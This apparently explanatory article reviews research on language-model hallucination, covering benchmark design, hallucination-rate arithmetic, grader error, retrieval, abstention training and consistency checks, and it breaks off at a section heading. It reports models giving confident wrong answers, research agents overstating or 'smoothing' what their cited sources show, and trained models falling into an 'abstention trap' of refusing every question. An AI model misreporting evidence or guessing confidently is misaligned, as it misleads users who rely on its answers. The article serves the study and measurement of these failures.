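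OpenAI's preprint argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. It describes a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. The program gives the chemical symbol for gold, adds 3 and 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything outside its range. It never hallucinates, but it is of little use to most people. Other theoretical work cited in the preprint points to the same difficulty for broad classes of languages, where a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

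### How much abstention costs

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model must give up many correct answers to avoid wrong ones, because it is poor at telling them apart. They think most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, and much less from models getting better at recognizing what they don't know.

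Good calibration is not enough for a model to identify which answers to withhold. A model that is right on 60 per cent of questions and reports 60 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. It also needs *discrimination*, which means higher confidence on correct answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

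Yona and colleagues found published AUROC values between about 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25 per cent of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent, the model must withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers, so out of 100 questions it gives 36 correct answers instead of 75. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28 per cent, and it becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. Even if every leaderboard were reformed, a developer who wants a helpful product would have an obvious reason not to accept this loss.

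Yona and colleagues describe their claim that models cannot do much better as a conjecture. To support it, they cite studies in which models gave false answers with high internal confidence, and others in which methods for reading truth from a model's internal states worked on one set of questions and failed on another. They also cite an experiment in which training models to confess to intentional rule-breaking did not lead them to report hallucinations. A rival view is that the internal states do contain the information and researchers need better tools to read it. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier gives that view some support, at least for unanswerable questions. Those may be easier to recognise than a wrong date that the model rates as highly as a right one, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

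Most of the other claims are compatible too. Even if a calibrated pretrained model must err on arbitrary facts, an assistant can avoid those errors by abstaining, because it no longer imitates its training text. OpenAI's question-and-answer program hallucinates under Xu and colleagues' definition and never does under OpenAI's, but both sides would predict the same output from it. Yona and colleagues accept that a model can reach zero errors by refusing every question on which it is unsure, but they object to losing the answers it would withhold. They prefer a model that gives its uncertain answers with an honest warning, which eliminates hallucination only if the word means a confident error.

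The main disagreement is over how much changing the incentives could achieve. In their own experiment, Kalai and colleagues told the four large models that abstaining would earn 75 or 90 per cent of the credit for a correct answer, which creates the same incentives as penalties of 3 and 9 for errors. The models abstained more often when abstaining earned more. But without the consistency check, all four still scored below zero on the equivalent penalty scale, where an abstention scores zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Telling these models the scoring rules was not enough to make them choose well when to abstain. The experiment changed only the instructions, however, and a model trained under such scoring might learn to make better use of whatever signals of uncertainty it has.

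## How hallucination is measured

Some of OpenAI's GPT-5 models get about 1 per cent of their claims wrong on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On the research questions in another test, HalluHard, GPT-5's hallucination rate is 91 per cent. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures, and both can be right because the tests differ. Half of HalluHard's research questions come from little-cited papers, and the model has to cite sources for its claims. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it, whereas a LongFact claim passes if a web search finds support for it. Any published hallucination rate depends on choices like these, and the most important is often the choice of denominator.

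### Five kinds of test

In a *closed-book* test, the model gets a short question and no documents or web search, so the answer has to come from its parameters. SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues used in their experiments, is a closed-book test in which each question has one short answer, so responses are easy to grade. It is of little use for measuring models that can search the web, because they have almost no room for improvement. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1 per cent for GPT-5-thinking with search, and the test itself has an estimated error rate of about 3 per cent. The main current closed-book test is AA-Omniscience, described below.

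Faithfulness tests give a model a document and compare its output with that document, as Maynez and colleagues did with BBC articles. The software company Vectara has run a public leaderboard of this kind since 2023, using a detection model instead of human annotators. Vectara later rebuilt it with a harder dataset because models' scores had bunched together at the top. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still often contradict their sources or add unsupported material, even when they have the relevant text.

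Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a newer, stricter test of this kind, a version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey in which agents write legal documents from case files. Three judge models grade each document against a list of criteria. A document scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion.

Google's FACTS Leaderboard is a broader factuality benchmark. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time, and search tools help. That article is a lightly edited AI summary of the research paper, so the figure needs some caution. It is also unclear whether the figure counts abstentions as errors.

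To grade a long answer, evaluators usually split it into single claims and check each one. LongFact does this with a program called SAFE, in which a language model extracts the claims, writes several Google queries for each, and decides whether the results support it. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE reads only the search-result snippets. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, and it can accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. HalluHard also splits answers into claims, but it adds follow-up questions and citations, and its checker reads the cited sources.

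All these tests use questions prepared for testing. A developer can instead test a new model on questions people actually ask. The developer samples real conversations with its product, removes personal details, has the new model answer the same prompts, and has a second model with web search check the claims. Outsiders cannot rerun such a test because the conversations are private. The mix of prompts also changes as the product and its users change, so figures from two system cards (the reports developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards) may be based on quite different questions.

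### AA-Omniscience

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a closed-book test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six fields: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models.

The researchers had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources and then revise or discard the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 narrowed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough.

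The model being tested receives a question and its topic, with instructions to answer briefly and that, if it does not know, saying so is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then compares the response with the answer key and assigns one of four grades. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer in the key is 24.8. An answer of 25 is graded partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

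For the main score, these four grades lead to three outcomes. A correct answer earns one point, an incorrect answer loses one, and a partial answer or an abstention earns nothing. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

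Accuracy and the net score cover all questions, while the hallucination rate leaves out those the model got right. The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

The net score uses the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, except that the instructions omit the penalty. The penalty for an error is one point, which sets the confidence threshold at 50 per cent. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract only half a point, which would lower the threshold to one third.

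The grader counts hedged answers as abstentions. In one of its examples, a model answers that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader marks this response as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. This rule fits Kim and colleagues' definition of hallucination but gives no credit for the hedged answers that Yona and colleagues prefer.

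### Why GPT-5.5 did not hallucinate 86 per cent of the time

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 57 per cent. Its net score was 20, and its reported hallucination rate was 86 per cent. These numbers fit together as follows, for every 100 questions:

- GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly, which leaves 43.
- It gave a wrong answer to 86 per cent of those 43, or about 37.
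- It gave a partial answer or none to the other 6.
- Its net score was therefore 57 − 37 = 20.

GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 37 of every 100 questions in a set chosen for its difficulty. The claim that it "hallucinates 86 per cent of the time" makes it sound as if 86 of every 100 answers were false. Of its answers that were simply right or wrong, about 61 per cent were right.

When GPT-5.5 failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 86 per cent of the time instead of admitting that it did not know. This is a serious weakness, but users cannot apply the figure to a particular answer, because they would first have to know that the answer was wrong.

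Artificial Analysis used "hallucination" in two senses when it launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It announced that all but three models were "more likely to hallucinate than give a correct answer", a comparison of wrong answers with correct ones. The hallucination rate in the same announcement is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct.

A low hallucination rate can also mislead. The table below shows the results of four models on the original 6,000 questions. All figures except the hallucination rate and the net score are percentages of the questions, and some are calculated from rounded published values.

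| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, has a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.5, but only about 42 per cent of its definite answers are correct, compared with 61 per cent of GPT-5.5's.

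Which model is preferable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5.5 is well ahead. Haiku overtakes it only when the penalty is about 2.7 times the credit for a right answer, and by then both models score far below zero, so it would be better to ask neither. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models like Haiku are more useful when they pass the questions they cannot answer to a search tool.

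### How a tiny model scored 1 per cent

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1 per cent. With about one billion parameters, it is tiny by current standards and can store very few of the facts in the test. It can reach 1 per cent only by declining almost every question it cannot answer.

Suppose a model answers 2 of 100 questions correctly, gets 1 wrong and declines 97. Its hallucination rate is 1/98, or about 1 per cent, and its net score is 1, but it would be of little use as a source of facts.

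Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the net score. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested in 2025. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42 per cent of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65 per cent. By September 2026 the leading net score was 44, so a model that declined everything would no longer have ranked near the top.

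The hallucination rate still counts separately in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10 per cent in the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5 per cent. A model that declined every question would therefore get no points for accuracy and the full five points for not hallucinating.

### Version 1.1

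Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test in October 2026, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that most models had come to answer correctly, along with the 600 it had published in 2025. It also added new questions and corrected existing ones that were ambiguous or wrong. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas the 2025 paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Removing easy questions lowers a model's score even if the model has not changed. Most models do score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46. The change did not shift every model's score by the same amount, so subtracting a constant from an old score does not give the new one.

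On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. With 3,000 questions in the test, chance in their selection can move a score by two or three points in either direction. Carbon's lead is larger than that, but the gap between the two Claude models is not.

In the published figures, Carbon's hallucination rate was 11 per cent. Together with its net score, this implies that it answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and about 5 per cent wrongly. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but gave about four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. It got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent.

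Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. It is not among the top three on net score, so it cannot have answered more than about half the questions correctly. Argon looks like a strong model that often declines to answer, though the hallucination rate alone would not distinguish it from a tiny model that knows almost nothing.

### HalluHard

AA-Omniscience tests models on single short questions. HalluHard, published in February 2026, comes closer to how professionals use chatbots. Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions include bar exam problems, such as whether a court should admit certain testimony. The research and medical questions come from papers and guidelines that were available when the models were trained.

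A second language model simulates the user. It generates two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

A model extracts individual claims from these answers, each with the source cited for it. Another model searches the web for the source in up to five rounds and downloads full pages and PDFs where necessary. The program selects the most relevant passages, up to roughly 1,500 words, and a judge model uses them to decide whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

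To save money, the researchers ran only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three citation-based fields and checked five claims per answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per field for each model. They ran all 200 programming questions. For these, the judge checks for inventions such as a command to install a nonexistent package or a call to a function that a package lacks. If it finds even one, the whole response counts as hallucinated.

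The table shows the results for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search. The figures are percentages of claims, except for programming, where they are percentages of responses.

| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
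| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The headline hallucination rates for Opus 4.5, 60 per cent without search and just over 30 per cent with it, are averages of three rates measured per claim and one measured per response, so they have no single denominator. On the three citation-based fields alone, its rate falls from about 71 per cent to about 31 per cent with search. However, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming with search, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse at law.

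The test measures whether a reader who follows a citation will find support for the claim, not whether the claim is true. A true claim attached to the wrong paper counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 60 per cent does not mean that 60 per cent of what Opus 4.5 wrote was false. A lawyer or a doctor can reasonably demand citations that support the claims. But without search, the model has to cite papers from memory, which few people could do reliably either.

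For the research questions, Fan and colleagues measured faulty references and unsupported content separately. Search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, and the share whose content the source did not support from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. With search, then, the typical error is citing a real paper that does not support the claim. This is harder to catch than an invented title because the reader has to read the paper.

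Even with search, 51.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims were unsupported, a much higher share than for Opus 4.5. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.2 cites research papers more often, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results, while Claude tends to cite encyclopedic sources. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from citing pages that are easier to read but not necessarily the best evidence.

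A smaller experiment with 350 short questions tested when models decline to answer. Some questions were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer questions about invented items but guessed when asked about real, obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training text contains enough about an obscure item to encourage a guess but too little to support a correct answer. If so, a test that relies on made-up names will make models look more cautious than they are.

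Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are no longer their developers' newest models, so HalluHard's figures describe the start of 2026.

### From one wrong claim to one wrong answer

Developers who test on user conversations can count the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. The second number is usually much larger. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, then an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

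1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Some GPT-5 models reach a 1 per cent error rate per claim on LongFact. At this rate, an answer with 5 claims has about a 5 per cent chance of containing an error. With 20 claims the chance is 18 per cent, and with 50 claims it is 39 per cent. A company could truthfully advertise that 99 per cent of its model's claims are correct even though nearly one in five of the model's 20-claim answers contains an error.

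Errors are not really independent. A model that misidentifies a person will probably get several facts about that person wrong in the same answer. In HalluHard, between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first answer turned up again later in the conversation. When errors cluster, the same number of errors affects fewer answers. With 20 claims per answer and a claim rate of 1 per cent, the share of flawed answers can be anywhere from 1 per cent, if the errors fill whole answers, to 20 per cent, if no answer contains more than one. Developers therefore have good reason to publish both the claim rate and the share of flawed answers.

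Each measure can also improve without the model becoming more reliable. A model can lower its claim rate by padding its answers with obvious truths, and its response rate by writing shorter answers. Fan and colleagues try to limit this by checking the same number of claims from each answer. This stops models that write long answers from dominating the count, but easy claims still dilute the difficult ones.

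Which measure is better depends on how the answer will be used. The share of claims that are wrong matters to someone looking up one date in a long answer, while someone filing the whole answer as a report needs to know whether it contains any error and how serious the error is. Both measures count a wrong middle initial the same as a wrong dose unless the grader also records severity.

### Graders and answer keys

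Most current tests use a language model as the grader because human grading is slow and expensive. Fan and colleagues checked their automatic judge by having two postgraduates examine more than 120 claims from ten research answers, which took them about ten hours. The two agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The automatic judge matched their consensus 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent for SAFE. It matched 97.0 per cent of the time on whether the cited source existed as described.

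These are good results for an automatic judge, but the measured rate could still be far off. If the judge is wrong about 12 per cent of claims, a measured rate of 30 per cent could correspond to a true rate of 18 per cent, if all its mistakes are false alarms, or 42 per cent, if they are all misses. In practice the mistakes will partly cancel out. The sample was also small and came from one field, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates, if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them.

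Grader error matters most when the true hallucination rate is low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are false and the grader catches all of them, but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the true ones. It will report about 20 false claims, twice the real number. A reported rate near 1 per cent therefore depends partly on the quality of the grader.

The instructions given to a grader can also contain errors. AA-Omniscience's original instructions required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but included an example in which "1.75" counts as correct for a height of 1.73 metres. In another example, "100.2 million" is correct where the key is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct where the key is 28. Such cases probably affect few questions, but they show that the boundary between correct, partially correct and incorrect answers depends partly on the grader's interpretation.

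Some graders have no way to detect certain inventions. In GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents that Artificial Analysis also runs, the judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document, so it will miss an invented detail that no criterion covers. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects, the judge is told to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail an answer because the judge could not open the source. A well-formed but invented citation could therefore pass. A high score on such tests is evidence of useful work, but only weak evidence that the work contains no hallucinations.

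A grader may also favour models from its own family. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to reduce this bias. AA-Omniscience uses a single OpenAI grader, and an OpenAI model wrote the original questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions' wording might suit GPT-5 models. The effect cannot be very large, because the leading models in both November 2025 and November 2026 came from other companies.

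If 3 per cent of a test's answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97 per cent, and a model that scores higher has probably reproduced some of the mistakes. Hallucination rates are distorted more, because their denominator shrinks as models improve. The perfect model would have a hallucination rate of 100 per cent on AA-Omniscience's formula, because the 3 per cent of its answers marked incorrect would be its only non-correct responses.

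Developers may train models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. This suggests the two sets are equally hard, but a comparison made at launch cannot show whether later models were trained on the public set.

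### What the trend is

The original version of AA-Omniscience gives the clearest series, because Artificial Analysis put the same set of questions to successive generations of models.

| Date | Highest net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) |
| April 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| September 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

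The best net score rose by 39 points in ten months. Some of that rise may be an artefact of the researchers using 2025 models to filter the questions for difficulty, which puts those models at a disadvantage. If two models each know a random half of all facts, and a tester keeps only the questions that one of them gets wrong, the other will still answer half of those correctly and look far better. Later models benefit in the same way, even if they know no more.

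The 600 published questions could have helped later models too, but only to a limited extent. A model that had memorised them all and otherwise performed like Claude 4.1 Opus would have had a net score of about 14 instead of about 5, still far short of 44.

Most of the improvement seems to come from models knowing more. GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly in November 2025 and got 49 per cent wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 per cent correctly in September 2026 and got 24 per cent wrong. Wrong answers therefore fell by half, but the hallucination rate fell much less, from 81 per cent to about 73. If Fable 5.1 had guessed as often as GPT-5 on the questions it could not answer, it would have got about 27 per cent wrong instead of 24. Roughly nine tenths of the reduction in wrong answers therefore came from greater knowledge, and the rest from guessing less often. Yona and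 colleagues also think most progress has come from greater knowledge.

Gemini 4 Carbon is an exception. On version 1.1 it answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly and only about 5 per cent wrongly, so at least one leading model now combines wide knowledge with restraint. It is unknown how many of the questions it declined it would have got right. To find out, researchers would have to make it guess on them.

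HalluHard also shows newer models doing better, though over a shorter period. GPT-5's average hallucination rate was 71.8 per cent and GPT-5.2's was 58.8, both without extended reasoning or search. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions fell from 46.4 per cent with no reasoning to 25.7 per cent with the most, but Opus 4.5's hardly changed.

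The evidence supports the conclusion that the best models of late 2026 give fewer wrong answers to hard factual questions than those of late 2025, but not that hallucination in general has fallen by some percentage. AA-Omniscience's questions are in English, many rest on British and American sources, and the models answer without the search tools that many products now include. Its results cannot be converted into the chance of getting a false answer to an ordinary question asked in another language or halfway through a long conversation.

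## What reduces hallucination and what it costs

A product team can reduce false answers by giving the model better information through retrieval, including web search. It can also use abstention training and consistency checks to hold back answers that are likely to be wrong, or have a second model or a person check an answer before anyone acts on it. All of these methods leave some errors, and they cost money, take time or withhold some correct answers.

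### Retrieval and web search

Retrieval adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. On HalluHard, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate. A sourced answer can still be wrong if the source is bad, the model misreads a good passage, or the answer claims more than the cited page supports.

LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters claimed that retrieval avoided hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested both companies' legal research tools and found that each hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

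Later tests do not directly update those figures. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested ChatGPT, three specialist products and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the test did not include the market leaders.

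*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives more detail, though on systems built by researchers. The study combined four models with two search methods: BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5, which compares meanings. The 317 questions concerned the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. An answer counted as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support at least one of its claims. GPT-5 with BM25 did best overall, hallucinating in 20 per cent of its GDPR answers and 8 per cent of its civil code answers. The worst system hallucinated in nearly half of its GDPR answers.

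No search method was best for every model. On the GDPR questions, switching from BM25 to E5 raised GPT-5's hallucination rate from 20 to 36 per cent but lowered GPT-4's from 31 to 20. The results also changed on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. On the civil code questions in that set, GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated in 34 per cent of its answers and GPT-4 with E5 in 9 per cent. The exact rates should be treated with caution. A stricter measure, which counts only contradicted claims, should never exceed the broader one, but for GPT-4 with E5 on the expert's GDPR questions the stricter measure was 18 per cent and the broader one 4 per cent. The two measures evidently rely on different checks.

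Questions with a false premise were often among the hardest. One question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. A search for this rule will return passages about real duties, and the model has to detect that none of them contains it. Das and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

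Web search adds the risk of relying on a bad source. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots rejected that premise, and on average they debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

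Good sources do not guarantee a good summary either. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examines the summaries that Google places above its search results. The researchers ran 55,393 searches in March and April 2026 and checked about 98,000 claims against the pages that the summaries cited. The cited sites had higher credibility scores than the ordinary first-page results, but about 11 per cent of the claims lacked support or contradicted the cited pages, according to the researchers' university (WashU, 2026). An average overview makes about 13 claims, so more than one claim per overview has this problem on average.

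Only 2,609 of the claims, or under 3 per cent, conflicted directly with a cited page. Some of the unsupported claims were probably true. Weather summaries, for example, often take temperatures from Google's own data feeds, which the researchers could not check.

Research agents, which read many pages and write long reports, make the subtler error of drawing conclusions that are stronger than the cited evidence as a whole supports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this *smoothing*. In one example, a report concluded that one way of generating images looked more promising than another. A cited paper reported that its system won in human evaluations, but it also contained a test on which that system lost. A check that looks for one supporting passage would accept the conclusion.

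The researchers detect smoothing by extracting a report's main conclusions and having one agent search the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion and another for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then rates each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. At least 22 per cent of conclusions scored 3 or more for every system on every set of questions. The share was 25 to 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. Smoothing may occur partly because agents don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited, although it was among the least prone to smoothing.

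### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Scoring by accuracy alone encourages guessing, and ordinary reinforcement learning often does too. *TruthRL* (2025) explains how. The training program has the model answer a question several times, scores the answers, and makes those that score above their average more probable. Suppose one of two answers is wrong and the other is "I don't know". If both score the same, the model learns nothing from the pair. If the wrong answer scores −1 and the abstention 0, the average is −0.5 and the abstention becomes more probable. But if the other answer is correct and scores 1, the abstention falls below the average and becomes less probable. The model should therefore learn to abstain mainly on questions it rarely gets right.

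*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained separate copies of a small model on mathematics problems, each with a different penalty for errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining on medical exam questions.

| Model and task | Reward setting | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
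|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | Error 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | Near 0 |
| | Error −1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | About 6 |
| | Error −10 | About 63 | 2.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, medicine | Abstention −0.25 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| | Abstention 0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| | Abstention 0.3 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medicine | Abstention −0.25 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| | Abstention 0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
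| | Abstention 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

In the mathematics experiment, a penalty of 1 prevented about five wrong answers per 100 problems and lost one correct answer. Raising the penalty to 10 prevented three or four more wrong answers but lost about 25 more correct ones.

Granite, the weakest model, stopped answering altogether when abstention earned 0.3, probably because answering earned it less. Before training, it got 47 per cent of the questions right and 53 per cent wrong, so answering everything would have earned about −0.06 per question. Qwen-3-4B started with 67.5 per cent correct, so answering everything would have earned it 0.35 per question, slightly more than abstaining. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's change was much larger than that.

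Training can also push a model into what *KARL* (2026) calls an "abstention trap", where it stops attempting answers before it has learned to answer. Early in training, a weak model produces many groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so training keeps favouring abstention. On Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97 per cent of the easy puzzles at one point, though the rate later fell to about 10 per cent. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

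The opposite problem arises when a model never abstains, because training then has no abstentions to reward. This happened with Granite on open-ended mathematics problems. Jha and colleagues overcame this by first training the model on examples in which they had replaced 30 per cent of the answers with "I don't know".

These experiments used models with at most about 4 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently. Instructions alone are a poor substitute for training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for an error, and the models typically still abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of questions. They also trained one model to adjust to the penalty stated in each question, but it responded only weakly. This is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in the question.

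### Checking whether repeated answers agree

A model with no firm basis for an answer will often give a different one each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test that needs no answer key. The software asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then computes the *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely the answers spread across the groups:

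H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The table applies this simple version of the formula to three of the paper's examples, using the three sampled answers the paper prints for each.

| Question | Sampled answers | Size of groups | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country's national music is fado? | Portugal, three times | 3 | 0 |
| When did BSkyB launch its digital service? | 1998, once; 1 October 1998, twice | 1 and 2 | 0.64 |
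| What does the stard10 protein do? | Regulates the cell's skeleton; regulates meiotic recombination; regulates lipid metabolism | 1, 1 and 1 | 1.10 |

A product could answer the fado question and withhold or flag the stard10 answer. The BSkyB result is a false alarm. The answers agree, but the software puts them in separate groups because the year does not imply the exact date.

Farquhar and colleagues normally calculated semantic entropy by sampling ten extra answers and comparing their meanings. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. For a long text, the software has to extract each claim, write questions that the claim would answer, and sample answers to each question.

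Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats. If a model learned a popular misconception or an outdated dose from its training text, all ten samples may agree, which makes the entropy zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is not suited to such errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is no better than chance.

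In tests of models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer each time. If that pattern holds for newer models, consistency checks will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

Retrieval can also make a wrong answer consistent. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested a filter that combined agreement between samples, agreement between paraphrases, and overlap with the supplied text. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o usually chose one and repeated it, so the filter let through an unjustified answer on 7 of 10 questions. An instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient made the model abstain on all 10, but also made it refuse 1 of 10 answerable questions. The test was small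 and used old models, but it is a reason to combine methods that fail in different cases.

### A second model or a person

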